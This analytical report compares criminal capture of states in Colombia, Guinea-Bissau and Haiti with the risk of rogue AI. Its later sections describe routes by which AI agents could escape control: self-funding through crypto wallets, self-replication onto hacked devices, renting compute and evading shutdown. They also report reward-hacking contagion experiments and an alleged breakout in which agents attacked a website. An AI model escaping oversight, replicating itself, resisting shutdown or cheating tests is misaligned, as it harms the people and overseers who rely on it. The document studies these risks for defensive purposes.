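|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income the state could not cut off | Cocaine sales abroad: 9 years | Cocaine fees: no notice | Ransoms and road tolls: about 3 years | All three |
| Officials who depended on the criminals | Some judges, police and legislators: 9 years | President and army chiefs: no notice | Politicians who used gangs to win votes: 5 years | All three |
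| Enforcers outmatched or bought | Police and judges bribed or killed: 15 years | Army beyond civilian control: 7 years | Police deserting: nearly 2 years | All three |
| Disputed government or policy | Extradition: over 10 years | Presidency, after a civil war: 7 years | Rule by decree: 4 years | All three |
| Cooperation among rivals | MAS: 9 years | Traffickers did not need it | G9: under 4 years; Viv Ansanm: 5 months | Two |
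| Delay between warning and response | Not usually | Only after the breakdown | Henry's unanswered request for troops: 16 months | Haiti only |

Delay is the weakest item on the list. In Colombia, guards were missing from the Palace of Justice three weeks after the police warned of an attack, but presidents usually responded to a famous murder within days. In Guinea-Bissau, the American sting came more than seven years after the fisherman found cocaine in the sea. That delay helped the network survive but cannot explain how it began.

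The other conditions fit the cases partly because they are loosely worded. "Disputed government or policy" covers both a civil war and an argument over a treaty, and almost every democracy has a dispute over some treaty or law. "Outmatched or bought" covers both Haitian police who had too few guns and well-armed generals in Bissau who were bought.

"Income the state could not cut off" also covers very different businesses. *Criminal malpractice* (Blattman, 2025), a comparison of organised crime in six places, reports that extortion tends to be unpopular and not very profitable, whereas drug sellers have repeat customers, which makes their income harder to cut off.

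The conditions that appeared earliest were generally the vaguest. Colombians argued about extradition for more than ten years, and nobody could have told from the argument alone whether the traffickers would win. The founding of Viv Ansanm was a much more specific warning, but it came only five months before the offensive, and the alliance seemed to fall apart within days of forming.

The criminal threat in Guinea-Bissau came with the least warning. In 2004 an observer could have seen a mutinous army and an elite that had sold weapons to foreign separatists, but little sign yet of a cocaine network. Waiting for the cocaine money to appear would have left no time to act, but if the country's weakness alone had been reason enough to act, many other poor countries would have been a concern too.

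### Cape Verde and Ecuador

Cape Verde, an archipelago off Senegal, is on the same cocaine route as Guinea-Bissau. Both were Portuguese colonies, and one party governed both countries until 1980. Traffickers bring South American cocaine to the islands on fishing boats and other vessels, store it and send it on to Europe. ENACT's *Africa Organised Crime Index 2025* (2025) gives Cape Verde the best score in Africa for resilience, meaning the ability to resist organised crime:

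| Score out of 10 | Cape Verde | Guinea-Bissau |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine trade (higher is worse) | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Foreign criminals (higher is worse) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Criminals inside the state (higher is worse) | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Courts and prisons (higher is better) | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Police (higher is better) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Government transparency (higher is better) | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Overall resilience (higher is better) | 6.54 | 2.67 |

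Cape Verde holds regular elections, its courts are largely independent, and its police have helped foreign agencies seize several multi-tonne loads of drugs. But border police have asked migrants for bribes, and officials have reportedly had contact with traffickers. The courts are slow, and the coastguard cannot watch all of the country's waters. Still, nobody has shown that traffickers can count on the president or the army.

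The comparison is good evidence that a large flow of cocaine does not by itself lead to the capture of a government, but weaker evidence that good courts made the difference. The scores are based on experts' judgement, and an expert who thinks of Cape Verde as honest will probably rate both its courts and its officials well. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because courts stay independent more easily where traffickers have not bought the politicians who appoint the judges.

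Ecuador's experience was closer to Haiti's. In January 2024 the leader of the Choneros, one of the country's most powerful gangs, disappeared from prison. Inmates took guards hostage in several prisons, and gunmen seized a television studio in Guayaquil during a live broadcast. President Daniel Noboa declared an internal armed conflict and sent in the army. The police arrested the gunmen at the studio within hours, the prisoners released their hostages within about a week, and the government survived. That April, Ecuadorians voted to allow the extradition of their own citizens, which Colombia's assembly had banned for Colombians in 1991.

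Ecuador had several of the conditions in the table. Its gangs earned money from cocaine bound for other countries, and a month before the attacks, prosecutors had arrested judges and police officers accused of helping a trafficker. But the main gangs were rivals, Noboa had won an election only three months earlier, and he responded almost at once. He also had a working army, while Haiti's could do very little.

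Ecuador's government may also have survived partly because nobody was seriously trying to take its capital. Blattman attributes the violence there since 2020 mainly to foreign groups fighting over international smuggling routes. Ecuador had few neighbourhood gangs that a larger group could take over or unite, and it is unclear how much city territory those gangs controlled. A gang that makes its money from cocaine shipments needs ports and roads, and has much less to gain from taxing the capital's markets. Murders fell in 2024 but rose again in 2025, so the army did not solve the problem either.

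The government's right to rule was not in serious dispute in Cape Verde or Ecuador. The same was true of Colombia's elected presidents, and traffickers still forced a change of policy there, so legitimacy alone does not explain the difference. Criminal income was not sufficient for breakdown in Cape Verde and Ecuador, but because both differ from the three failures in several other ways, we can't tell which of those differences protected them.

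### Why three failures cannot show a cause

A condition shared by Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti is a useful warning sign only if it is less common in countries where containment holds. All three have a national football team, for example, but so do most countries that stayed in control. More plausible conditions have to pass the same test. Studying only failures can show what they had in common, but not whether successful countries had it too.

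At least one condition in the table is very common. *2025 index reveals surging organised crime and weakening defences across Africa*, from the South African research institute ISS, reports that state-linked actors drive organised crime in nearly half of African nations. Either criminals already control public office in these countries, or corrupt officials are common in countries that still mostly contain organised crime.

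A sign that precedes every breakdown can therefore still be a poor predictor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a sign also appears in 30 percent of safe years, and that breakdown occurs in 1 percent of all years. Now take 10,000 country-years, each of which is one country in one year. There are 100 breakdowns, all of them preceded by the sign, and 9,900 safe years, of which 2,970 also have the sign. The risk when the sign is present is

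100 / (100 + 2,970) ≈ 3.3 percent

The sign roughly triples the estimated risk of a breakdown, but about 97 percent of the countries that show it don't break down. Its absence is more informative, because in this example no country without the sign breaks down.

Combining signs helps only if they do not always appear together. If a second sign also precedes every breakdown and appears independently in 30 percent of safe years, only 891 safe years have both signs, and the risk with both is about 10 percent. A third such sign raises it to 27 percent. But weak police, bribed officials and disputed elections tend to occur in the same countries. If the second sign appears exactly where the first does, the risk stays at 3 percent. The four conditions that all three countries shared therefore probably amount to fewer than four separate warnings.

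Whether a 3 percent risk justifies action depends on the action's downsides. A government might reasonably audit its police payroll at that level of risk, but few would invite in foreign troops.

### How well statistical forecasts have done

In 2010 *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, compared countries that became unstable with similar countries that stayed stable. Medical researchers study rare diseases the same way, by comparing patients with similar healthy people. The study, funded by the CIA, counted civil wars, collapses of democracy or central authority, and mass killings by governments. It found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9 percent of country-years.

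For 117 of these episodes they had usable data from two years before the trouble started. They matched each one with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. They then looked for the facts that best separated the two groups, and ended up with only four:

- the type of government
- infant mortality
- whether four or more neighbouring states had major armed conflicts
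- whether the state discriminated severely against a minority

The type of government was by far the most important factor. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where elections or political participation are flawed and rival blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. Its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy, which gives some support for including disputed governments among the warning signs. Dependence on oil or other resources did not improve the forecasts, though oil revenue is a poor proxy for income from ransoms or cocaine.

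The model correctly classified about 80 percent of the countries that became unstable and about 80 percent of those that did not. With data from four years ahead instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75 percent. The researchers then tested how the model would have done between 1995 and 2004. For each year, they estimated its weights from earlier data and flagged the fifth of countries at highest risk:

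| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 outbreaks of instability, which is impressive for four variables, but only 7 percent of the countries it flagged became unstable. In the matched sample, about 60 percent of flags would have been correct, because the researchers had selected cases so that a quarter were unstable. Across all country-years, fewer than 2 percent were unstable, so the same accuracy produced far more incorrect flags for each correct one. The flags were still useful, since a flagged country was over 20 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one.

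The test was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers re-estimated the weights for each year, but they had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which included most of the outbreaks they were trying to predict. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model predicted best during the test period and relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies with fairly low predicted risk, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a list of conditions drawn from Colombia in the 1980s may already be out of date.

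The model was also built to predict events other than criminals overpowering a state. Its 21 outbreaks include the civil war in Guinea-Bissau in 1998 and a political crisis in Haiti in 1999, but these came years before that happened in either country. Vieira's return in 2005 did not count as an outbreak, because he won an election and no civil war followed. Colombia was not eligible for a forecast in 1991, because Goldstone and colleagues left out countries where an episode was still under way, and they dated the start of its guerrilla war to 1984. A government can therefore count as stable under the model while traffickers control its leaders.

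Forecasts within countries have had similar trouble. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2019) used machine learning and unusually detailed local data to predict violence in Colombia and Indonesia a year ahead. The models reliably identified persistently violent places, but governments usually know about those already. They did poorly at predicting new outbreaks or escalations, where a warning would have been most useful. Even the best versions fell short of a workable early-warning system.

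A forecaster can catch more outbreaks by accepting more false alarms. *Predicting Local Violence* (Blattman, Blair and Hartman, 2014) studied communal, extrajudicial and criminal violence in 242 Liberian communities. The researchers trained their models on risk factors from 2008 and violence in 2010, then made forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data. The models predicted up to 88 percent of the violence, but overall accuracy was only 33 to 50 percent because they also flagged many communities that stayed peaceful. These false alarms may be acceptable if a warning leads only to a visit from a mediator.

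Forecasting before the results are known at least prevents researchers from fitting a model to them. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes a contest in which teams predicted battle deaths in conflicts involving a state, for every country and month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give probabilities for different death tolls instead of a single number. But even a perfect forecast of battle deaths would not identify a president who takes money from traffickers.

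### Low scores and low violence in a captured state

Measures of crime can also miss such a president. ENACT ranks Guinea-Bissau only 34th of 54 African countries for criminality, but scores its state-embedded criminals (officials who take part in crime or protect it) 8.5 out of 10. The ranking obscures this high score by averaging it with others.

Guinea-Bissau's overall score of 4.88 is the midpoint between its average score for 15 illegal markets, 4.17, and its average for five types of criminal, 5.60. The cocaine trade is one of the 15 markets, so it counts for only a thirtieth of the overall score. Raising the cocaine score from 8.5 to the maximum of 10 would add just 0.05. Officials who protect crime count for a tenth, the same as mafia-style groups, which score 1.0 because the country has none.

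The average can also improve while the main problem stays the same. Guinea-Bissau's overall score fell by 0.22 from the previous edition, partly because its score for extortion fell by three points and its score for heroin by two. The scores for cocaine and state-embedded criminals did not change.

Cape Verde scores worse than Guinea-Bissau for both mafia-style groups and extortion. This makes sense given that the army sells protection in Guinea-Bissau. Traffickers whose cocaine is under army guard have little use for a private mafia, and one would struggle to compete with the army.

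Violence can be low for the same reason. In the bribery model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a criminal group has to carry out its threat only against officials who refuse its bribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traffickers approach 100 officials and 15 refuse, which puts those 15 in danger. If a president friendly to the traffickers replaces them with people who will take the money, the traffickers control all 100 posts and have nobody left to attack, so violence falls.

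Traffickers who share reliable protection also have less reason to fight one another. Bird and colleagues report that violence between traffickers is rare in West Africa, and that networks that compete elsewhere often cooperate there. They estimate that half of the protection payments in the region's cocaine trade go to patronage networks, which gives many people a reason to keep the business quiet. Ministers named in cocaine scandals in Guinea-Bissau since 2021 have sometimes lost their posts, but only temporarily.

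The killings of 2009 are consistent with this explanation, because the murder of a few powerful men can change a government without noticeably raising the national murder rate. Power can also be seized without a murder. In 2023 armed soldiers stormed Guinea-Bissau's Supreme Court and occupied the office of the court's president, who then resigned.

Low violence can also mean that criminals are weak. Blattman arranges cities by how well organised their criminals are. In Bogotá and New York, individuals or small, short-lived groups commit most crime, and groups generally fight each other little. Violence is much worse where many small gangs or a few large alliances compete. It can fall again once a single organisation or cartel dominates a city, as the Primeiro Comando da Capital has done in São Paulo. A low murder rate can therefore accompany either very weak or very strong organised crime.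 A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since fighting among Haiti's gangs dropped after they united against the government.

Drug seizures are also hard to interpret. According to Bird and colleagues, large seizures in West Africa tend to cluster when the system that protects traffickers is damaged, often during political upheaval. A run of large seizures may therefore mean that traffickers have lost their protectors in government, and a later drop may mean that they have found new ones.

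What happens after the police arrest somebody important reveals more than murder figures do. In Guinea-Bissau between 2005 and 2008, suspects repeatedly went free and cocaine vanished, at a time when murder figures would have shown little wrong. This test fails once the police stop making arrests.

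## How far a rogue AI resembles a criminal organisation

The history of Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti is useful for understanding rogue AI only if a rogue AI would face some of the same problems as a trafficker or gang leader, and in some ways it clearly would. A gang needs income, guns, and people who will carry out orders or ignore its crimes. An AI system running outside its developers' control would need money or stolen access, computers to run on, and people to do anything it could not do online. Both would start out weaker than the authorities, so they would have reason to hide and to bribe or threaten anyone who might report them.

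This argument holds whatever the AI system's ultimate goal is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two technologies, uses the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of agents with very different aims to seek resources and protect themselves, since both help with almost any aim. Escobar and the Cali traffickers had very different temperaments, but they all needed money and wanted to stay out of prison.

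### Drug lords in prison and lawless companies

Said (2023), in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, argued that software confined to a computer could still do a lot of harm, just as some gang leaders kept running their businesses from prison. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán led Mexico's Sinaloa cartel through associates from jail, bribed almost everyone there so that he could escape, and ordered the murder of a guard who tried to stop him.

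In Said's scenario, companies hand their finances and security to AI because doing so raises their share prices. A system built to raise the share price then bribes or threatens one employee into helping it copy itself, and uses that employee to win over others. Said did not know how likely this was and offered the drug lords only as proof that it could happen. He added that AI systems in 2023 had weaker security than El Chapo's prison. Anyone on the internet could talk to them, and some developers published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone copy those models.

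El Chapo's example is limited evidence about AI because he arrived in prison with money, a cartel and a reputation for killing people, so his guards believed his threats. An AI system would have to acquire all of that from inside. El Chapo is now in a maximum-security prison in Colorado, and Said would like AI security to match or exceed that prison's. He was moved from a prison whose staff he could bribe to one run by a stronger state, which Escobar had feared would happen to him.

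*How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, offers another version of the comparison, starting with ordinary companies. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but gives them the simpler instruction to maximise profit within the law. Companies find loopholes, lobby for more favourable laws, and sometimes break the law when the fine costs less than obeying. In the extreme case, survival matters more than legality and the company becomes a criminal organisation. An AI system could develop in the same way if its instructions only roughly matched what people wanted. The comparison explains how a system could go rogue without anybody intending it, though it fits Escobar poorly, because he was a criminal from the start.

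*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI system might support itself. It would earn money into a cryptocurrency wallet that it controlled, pay for its own computing, and keep a reserve for months when its income fell short. Once it had saved enough, it would rent another server and start a copy there. In one variant, each copy shares its income with the original developer, who would then profit from not interfering with the copies, much as officers in Guinea-Bissau profited from letting the cocaine trade continue.

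### Copies, speed and punishment

Escobar had to find gunmen, pay them and worry about which of them would talk. Gaviria's surrender decree exploited the last of these problems by shortening sentences for traffickers who informed on their associates. An AI system that copies itself gets a fully trained helper each time, and Bengio points out that copies can pool what they learn. Copying therefore makes containment harder, but a method that detects or disables one copy will probably work on many of the others.

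*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers small models that spread across hacked household devices such as television boxes. Zhou and Freeman, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, think the number of copies might take days to double. If it took four days, defenders would have to remove half of all copies every four days just to stop the total from growing. If they removed 99 percent in a single sweep and then stopped, the total would recover within four weeks. Growth would slow as the system ran out of devices it could break into, but no gang could recover that quickly from losing 99 percent of its members.

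The police could confirm that Escobar was dead once they had his body. But Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

Speed makes containment harder too, mostly because governments are slow. Haiti waited 20 months for the first of the foreign forces it had requested, and a system that doubled every four days would have run out of devices to infect long before then. A large technology company can respond quickly by updating many machines at once, but Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to fix their software.

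Colombia's traffickers feared punishment so much that they fought a war over it, but punishment would have much less effect on an AI system. Nobody can jail a model, and deleting one copy does little damage to the rest. The threat of a shutdown might still influence a system that needed to keep running to achieve its aims, but only if it could avoid the shutdown by behaving better. Developers would presumably switch off any system they caught acting without permission, however mildly it had behaved. Cartels faced a similar situation during Calderón's crackdown in Mexico, when they gained nothing by staying peaceful.

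The loss of deterrence makes a rogue AI harder to contain. Containment is not hopeless, because the AI's human helpers can still go to prison, and the police could put pressure on them as they would on a cartel's money launderers. But some helpers might not realise that their employer was an AI, and the threat of prison does not deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong.

### Other people's computers and the developer's switch

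Haitian gangs could live and store their guns in the streets they controlled, but an AI system needs hardware that somebody owns, powers and connects to a network. The owner can unplug that hardware, which makes containment easier and may be defenders' biggest advantage. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that a few factories make almost all high-end AI chips.

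The owner first has to notice the intruder. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of new technology, told Ortutay that a system might rent computing from an outside provider. He said there would then be "no one to turn you off", because either the system would be paying its own bills or the people paying would not know it was there. The owner of a cheap television box is even less likely to check.

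Owners may also be unwilling to shut an AI down. Barnett expects restraining AI to become politically harder as businesses, armies and individuals come to depend on it. A hospital that could not work without a suspect system would have a strong reason to keep using it while looking for a replacement. Haiti's government, in a similar position, negotiated when the G9 blocked the fuel terminal.

The developer's power over its own model has no real equivalent in the fight against organised crime. A developer can test a model's reactions a thousand times and try to retrain it, which no Colombian president could do with Escobar, and can switch the model off if the retraining fails. This makes containment much easier as long as the model stays on the developer's computers and the developer's tests can detect the problem.

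A developer's power over its model is of very little use after a copy escapes, because retraining the original doesn't change the copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep running after their organisation thinks it has shut them down. Outsiders could still trace these agents' actions back to the organisation, but nobody would be supervising them. A developer might also hesitate too long to use its power, because a company that earns a lot from a model has a motive to explain away early signs of trouble. Haiti's politicians had a similar motive while the gangs were still delivering votes.

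### Rogue replication: a nuisance or something worse?

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a danger it called rogue replication, in which AI agents would obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Developers had already taken the idea seriously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research group Palisade, notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability to track and guard against.

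Palisade has since got models to break into test machines and start working copies of themselves there, which has made the debate less hypothetical. Experts still disagree about how much an escaped system could do.

Those who expect rogue AI to be a contained nuisance point first to the size of the best models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay in September 2026 that the most capable models need massive data centres just to run. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes security experts who think that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention, and who worry more about human attackers using AI. Palisade also thinks that an AI system acting on its own initiative would face more barriers than one that people had deliberately set loose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites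 an earlier evaluation in which models managed many of the separate steps of replication but had trouble with one such barrier, identity checks.

Some sceptics object to the word "rogue". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called one widely reported break-in by OpenAI's models a case of negligence. He may be right, but a system that escaped through negligence would be no easier to catch.

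People who expect AI systems to overwhelm containment answer the argument about size in two ways. Barnett writes that developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run one copy. Companies need huge data centres because they serve millions of customers. Zhou and Freeman argue that even those few chips may be unnecessary, because models small enough for household devices are improving quickly and may be able to replicate soon after the end of 2026. They think such a system would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

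Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) collects reactions to Zhou and Freeman's work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own was unknown, but "not zero".

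Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different models in mind. A model small enough to run on a television box is much weaker than the best ones, which need expensive hardware that its owners are more likely to watch. The sceptics therefore have a good argument that the most capable models won't spread unnoticed in the near future. Their argument is weaker over several years, because small models keep matching what larger ones could do earlier. Defenders will have better AI too, and nobody knows which side will gain more from it.

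Barnett, who is worried about loss of control, accepts that some self-copying AI systems could spread widely without being able to cause a large-scale disaster. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thought the agents that AI companies were then using internally could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very hard to remove. It expected that limitation to change in the coming months.

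### Wanting to be left alone

Colombia's traffickers mostly wanted the state to leave them alone, so the government could get a truce by changing its policy. A rogue AI might have no comparable truce to offer.

According to Bengio, a very capable system may do serious harm if people compete with it for resources or get in the way of its goals. A system whose only goal is to keep running might need just a few servers and avoid attention, like a trafficker in hiding. But it would never be secure while people could switch it off. It could therefore try to displace human control, because the only permanent remedy would be to remove people's ability to shut it down.

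Escobar had a milder form of the same problem when he held out for constitutional protection. But he needed that protection for only one lifetime, whereas software does not age. Other countries would also never have accepted him as head of a government, but software has no use for foreign recognition or aid.

None of this shows that a rogue AI would try to take over. An attempt would expose it to attack, so a system with poor chances would do better to stay hidden, as most traffickers do. Some aims may also be too narrow to require much power. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents in recent incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do", which suggests they were trying to finish tasks more than pursuing political ambitions. But a very capable system can still be dangerous when its task is narrow. Bengio gives the example of an AI system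 that is asked to fix the climate and treats humans as the main obstacle.

The difference in aims affects how much warning there would be. Violent lobbying has to be public, because a government cannot give in to a demand it has not heard. The Extraditables issued statements and Chérizier gave speeches. A system trying to take control would have no demand to make, and it would benefit from staying quiet until it was strong. Guinea-Bissau is probably a better guide to this danger than Colombia, because traffickers there paid a few powerful people and threatened hardly anyone.

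Even after an attack by a rogue AI, officials might not know whom they were fighting, whereas Colombian presidents usually had a fair idea of who had planted a bomb. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which players acted as senior US officials facing a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The responses they favoured against China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible, so they badly needed to identify the attacker first.

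A truce would also be riskier with a rogue AI, because it could copy itself. A government that tolerated one copy might soon be dealing with thousands, whereas Colombia still faced only one Escobar when its settlement with him broke down.

### Rescue and recovery

Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti all received help from stronger foreign states. American agents helped Colombia hunt Escobar and arrested Guinea-Bissau's Na Tchuto, and Kenya and El Salvador sent forces to Haiti. The help was often late, but the criminals could not seriously threaten the countries that sent it. For example, Haiti's gangs could block the fuel supply in Port-au-Prince but had no such power in Kenya.

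If a rogue AI got into one country's networks, other countries could help isolate it and supply clean equipment. Fewer countries could help as it spread, and borders might not slow it much. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade test in which an agent moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each. Anyone trying to remove those copies would need the cooperation of four governments. In a worldwide loss of control, no country would be able to help the others as Kenya helped Haiti.

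In the second half of the RAND exercises, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world. Many thought an effective response might by then be almost impossible. The scenario assumed the spread, so the exercises don't show how likely it is. The more useful result is the players' list of what they lacked: secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They said the United States had not prepared such a plan.

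Barnett mentions desperate measures that another RAND report explored, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. These might fail, since some data centres have shielding, and they would severely harm the people they were meant to save.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a newsletter post, describes a war game in Washington in which the players took a few months to unplug AI servers everywhere. By then a very capable system was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players judged that they had lost. Their judgment is weak evidence, but the game illustrates how a slow shutdown can fail even when every government agrees to it.

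The players had also switched off every AI system that might have hunted the rogue one. Other AI systems could perhaps serve as the missing rescuer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI systems loyal to humans could compete just as hard as disloyal ones, so the side with more resources should win. The post's objection is that people might have to hand the whole defence to systems they could not supervise. Colombia took a similar risk when it accepted the Cali cartel's help against Escobar, and within a year of his death the cartel was paying for a presidential campaign.

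Stronger defences might reduce the need for a rescuer. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. That optimism rests on engineering judgement, because nobody can yet test such defences against a superintelligence. The defences would also be useful against human attackers.

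Colombia recovered partly because it could keep trying after its policies failed. If each attempt to regain control has an even chance of success, a government that gets five independent attempts has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even a government with mediocre policies can therefore recover if it survives its mistakes. If a rogue AI could prevent a second attempt, the first would have to be very likely to succeed.

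Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are. He considers political influence by AI companies reversible, but the release of an AI model that can run and spread without people almost impossible to undo. He recommends acting early because he thinks there may be no clear sign before a point of no return.

His advice is most persuasive for systems powerful enough to cause a disaster. A weak system that nobody could fully remove might be tolerable, just as most countries tolerate some organised crime. But criminals do not usually become much more capable from one year to the next, and the AI system would be tolerable only if its escaped copies could not improve faster than the defences against them.

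## Which warning signs can be looked for in AI systems, and what is seen in 2026

Barnett thinks there may be no clear sign before people can no longer restrain AI, so developers and governments have to watch for less clear ones. The conditions that preceded breakdown in Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti suggest five such signs: AI agents joining in one another's misconduct, overseers depending on the systems they oversee, weakening oversight, models acting outside their permitted bounds, and slow responses when something goes wrong.

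These are inferences by analogy. The AI research behind them was not designed to compare models with cartels, and some of the conditions do not apply well to AI. A disputed presidency has no obvious equivalent in AI systems, and criminal income has only a partial one, because a model would have to get outside its permitted bounds before it could earn money for itself.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

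Colombia's traffickers and Haiti's gangs became more dangerous to the state once they stopped fighting one another. The equivalent in AI would be many agents breaking the same rule together, sharing methods or not reporting what the others had done.

Vaid (2026) tested part of this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single working session of an AI model. Vaid fixed the methods and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task.

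Some agents worked alone, while others could read a record of their teammates' submissions. In most of the team experiments, an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. In one experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels instead and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours.

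| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by the AI reviewer | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in a network | 2% |

The agents did not need to conspire to cheat. An "accepted" label may look like permission, and a teammate's code shows how to cheat. Even with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated because of a single sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first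 cheat in most of them.

So the results are good evidence of contagion but not of a pact. Gang leaders joined Viv Ansanm because each expected to gain from it, whereas these agents copied a stranger's code without any bargain. Contagion is probably easier to start than an alliance, and it may also be easier to interrupt. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

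The evidence from incidents outside experiments is more worrying but less certain. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the complaint alleges that around 1,200 agents had taken part in a message board, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim, but if it is true, the content of the agents' posts matters more than the number of agents who wrote them.

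Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of eight released Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tests did so in 38 percent of runs. This suggests that a habit of cheating on small tasks can make a model more likely to join in something much worse.

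### Overseers who need the systems they oversee

Haitian politicians who relied on gangs for votes found it hard to act against them. AI companies could face a similar problem if they could no longer do their work, including safety work, without the models they are meant to control.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent time for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, agents had worked less total time than humans. Agents now account for about three-quarters of all working time, though an hour of agent time is not necessarily worth as much as an hour of a researcher's.

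EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes a later OpenAI report that estimated how often agents finish tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded an estimated 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than from better models.

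A survey in the same report gives the most direct measure of dependence. The median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and people often overestimate how badly they would cope without a familiar tool. Still, few managers would willingly switch off a tool they value as much as two-fifths of their staff.

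Investors and suppliers depend on AI too. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Such large sums strengthen the motive to explain away early signs of trouble, though this does not prove that anyone does so.

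Anthropic's choice between two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5 shows how such a pressure can work on a small scale. One version was trained with exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, and the other was trained without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic chose it. The company now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

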